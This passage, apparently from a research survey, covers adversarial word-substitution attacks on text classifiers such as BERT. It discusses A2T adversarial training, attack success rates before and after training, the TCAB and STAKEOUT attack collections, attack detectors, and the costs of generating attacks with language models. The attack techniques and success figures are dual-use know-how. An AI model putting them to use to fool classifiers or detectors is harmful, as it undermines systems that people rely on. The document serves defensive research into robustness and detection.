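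- It ranks the words by the model's gradients, which takes one pass forwards and one backwards instead of a query per word. A developer who is training a model has its gradients anyway.
- It checks similarity with DistilBERT instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that can take up to 9 GB of a graphics card's memory.

TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Switching to gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988, or about 6 seconds per review. At these rates, 25,000 reviews would take about 1.7 days with A2T and 5 days with TextFooler.

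Yoo and Qi trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on ordinary texts, then for three more on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial texts. Before each of those three epochs, they attacked training texts in random order, aiming to collect adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. The table shows how often different attacks succeeded against BERT before and after this training.

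| Attack used in the test | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

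Training with A2T, a fast ranking attack, protected models on long reviews against the much slower swarm attack, even though the swarm takes its substitutes from a different source, HowNet. A developer working with long reviews may therefore not need to run the swarm to defend against it. On the shorter texts in MR and SNLI, the training helped much less against attacks other than A2T.

Adding more adversarial text does not always make a model more robust. On IMDB, Yoo and Qi tried adding adversarial examples equal to between 0% and 100% of the number of training texts, and 20% gave the most robust model. With 20,000 training reviews, that is 4,000 examples per epoch, so a full set of 25,000 adversarial examples may be more than adversarial training can use.

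But the developer has to keep making new examples, because the old ones fool the model less often as it changes. After A2T training, BERT correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary model on IMDB. New TextFooler attacks on the trained model still succeeded 66% of the time. The failed experiment by Alzantot and colleagues fits the same pattern, since the model learned the examples it saw but remained vulnerable to new ones.

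New examples also take longer to collect as the defence improves. At a success rate of 42.9%, collecting 4,000 examples takes about 9,300 attempts, or 15.5 hours at A2T's speed. At 12.7%, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would take 33 hours and produce only about 2,500 examples. These estimates assume that attacks succeed as often on training reviews as on test reviews, but they show why a search that takes minutes per text is impractical here.

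Yoo and Qi also tried a version of A2T that takes its substitute words from BERT. Training with this version made the models harder to fool in most tests, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 90.3% to 87.9%, while the standard version barely changed accuracy. They suspect that BERT's substitutes often change the meaning of the text, which would put wrong labels into the training data. In the human study, attacks of this kind preserved the original label least often, which supports their explanation.

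Fast attacks are also useful in related work. In 2025, researchers used a greedy attack to supply training examples for detectors of machine-written text.

### How large collections handle slow attacks

TCAB, the collection by Asthana and colleagues, contains about 1.5 million successful attacks on three transformer models. The texts come from six datasets of reviews, tweets and online comments. The collection is mainly meant for training classifiers that detect an attack or identify which attack produced a text.

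Xie, Brophy and colleagues tried every attack in two toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, for *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, and kept those that consistently fooled the models without crashing. Eight of TextAttack's 16 attacks passed, as did four of OpenAttack's 13. These twelve include four population methods: the original genetic algorithm, a faster version, an improved version, and particle swarm.

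TCAB limits every attack to 500 queries per text, which keeps slow methods from using up most of the computing time but also affects their success rates. The swarm attack succeeded on 72% of the short SST-2 texts but only 27% of IMDB reviews. The faster genetic algorithm succeeded on 11% of IMDB reviews, compared with 51% for TextFooler and 74% for DeepWordBug, which introduces misspellings.

The improved genetic algorithm produced no adversarial text on IMDB. Building its first population would take 693 queries for a 231-word review with three substitutes per word, which is more than the query limit allows. The limit may not fully explain the failure, because Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, also report that this attack fails on IMDB.

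The attacks didn't all run on the same number of texts either. Dividing successes by the success rate shows that four of TextAttack's methods each made over 90,000 attempts on SST-2, while the other four (BAE, TextFooler, TextAttack's version of TextBugger, and the faster genetic algorithm) each made about 6,000. These last four all check their candidates with a sentence encoder or a language model, so running time is a likely reason for the smaller number, though neither paper says so. The swarm made about 93,000 attempts, probably because it had no such check and the query limit stopped it early.

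TCAB therefore contains far more examples of some attacks than of others. DeepWordBug contributed about 212,000 texts and the faster genetic algorithm about 42,000. Asthana and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer attacks to balance the classes when they trained their detectors. The detectors distinguished altered from unaltered texts with an average accuracy of about 92%, and identified the attack correctly about 67% of the time.

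A detector may work without training examples from every slow attack. When Xie and colleagues left the faster genetic algorithm out of the training data, their best type of detector distinguished texts altered by that algorithm from unaltered ones with 88.5% average accuracy across the six datasets. But the training data included closely related attacks, such as the original genetic algorithm, so a completely new kind of search might be harder to detect.

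Generating and curating TCAB took 12 months. The human evaluation cost about $3,200, or $0.57 per text. At that price, checking the labels of the whole collection by hand would cost roughly $860,000.

Asthana and colleagues report that 67.6% of the texts in their sample kept their label, but they sampled about equally from most combinations of attack, model and dataset. Three quarters of the full collection comes from the sentiment datasets, where texts kept their labels least often. Weighting each dataset by its number of successful attacks lowers the estimate to about 57%, or around 880,000 usable texts. The rest could mislead a model in adversarial training, but they do less harm to a detector, which only has to learn that someone altered the text.

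Colombo and colleagues built a smaller collection, STAKEOUT, partly to save other researchers the computing time needed to run the attacks. It covers nine attacks, three datasets and two victim models. They also tried other attacks, but these either crashed or were too weak to fool the models. The only population method they kept was the improved genetic algorithm, so a defence that does well on STAKEOUT has been tested against very little sampling-based search.

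Their own detector needs adversarial texts only for testing, which takes far fewer of them than training would. It takes the victim's internal representation of an input and measures how deep it lies among the representations of ordinary training texts in the predicted class. It repeatedly divides the space in two at random and averages the share of those texts on the input's side. An input near the edge gets a low score, and the detector flags it as an attack.

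### Generating adversarial text without a search

Every attack described so far starts from an existing text and runs a new search for each one. A generative model moves most of that work into training. Researchers train it to write texts that express a chosen label but that the victim model misclassifies. It can then write as many texts as they need, regardless of how many source texts they have, with one query per text to confirm that the victim misclassifies it.

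A text written from scratch has no original to compare it with, so a similarity check can't help ensure that its label is correct. Someone has to judge whether a supposedly positive review really is positive. The generator may also need retraining whenever the victim model changes, which happens constantly in adversarial training.

Training a model can also take more computation than the model later saves. Li, Shi and colleagues trained a language model to imitate simulated annealing, but it would save computation overall only after about 74,000 MR reviews, and the MR training set has 8,500.

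Large language models avoid this cost because they can already rewrite text without further training. A 2025 method uses several language models together on each attack and costs $0.07 per input with GPT-4o. At that price, 25,000 reviews would cost $1,750 and the whole SNLI training set about $38,500. This is more expensive than running the 2018 genetic algorithm on a rented graphics card, but much faster if many requests run at once.

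If people check every successful text, the checking costs far more than the generation. Writing h for the price of a check, the cost of a usable example becomes

(c/s + h) / v.

With c at $0.07, h at $0.57, and both s and v at 80%, each usable example costs about $0.82, of which only $0.11 pays for the attack. A cheaper search could therefore save at most $0.11 per usable example. An attack that preserved more labels, raising v from 80% to 95%, would lower the cost to $0.69 even if c stayed the same.
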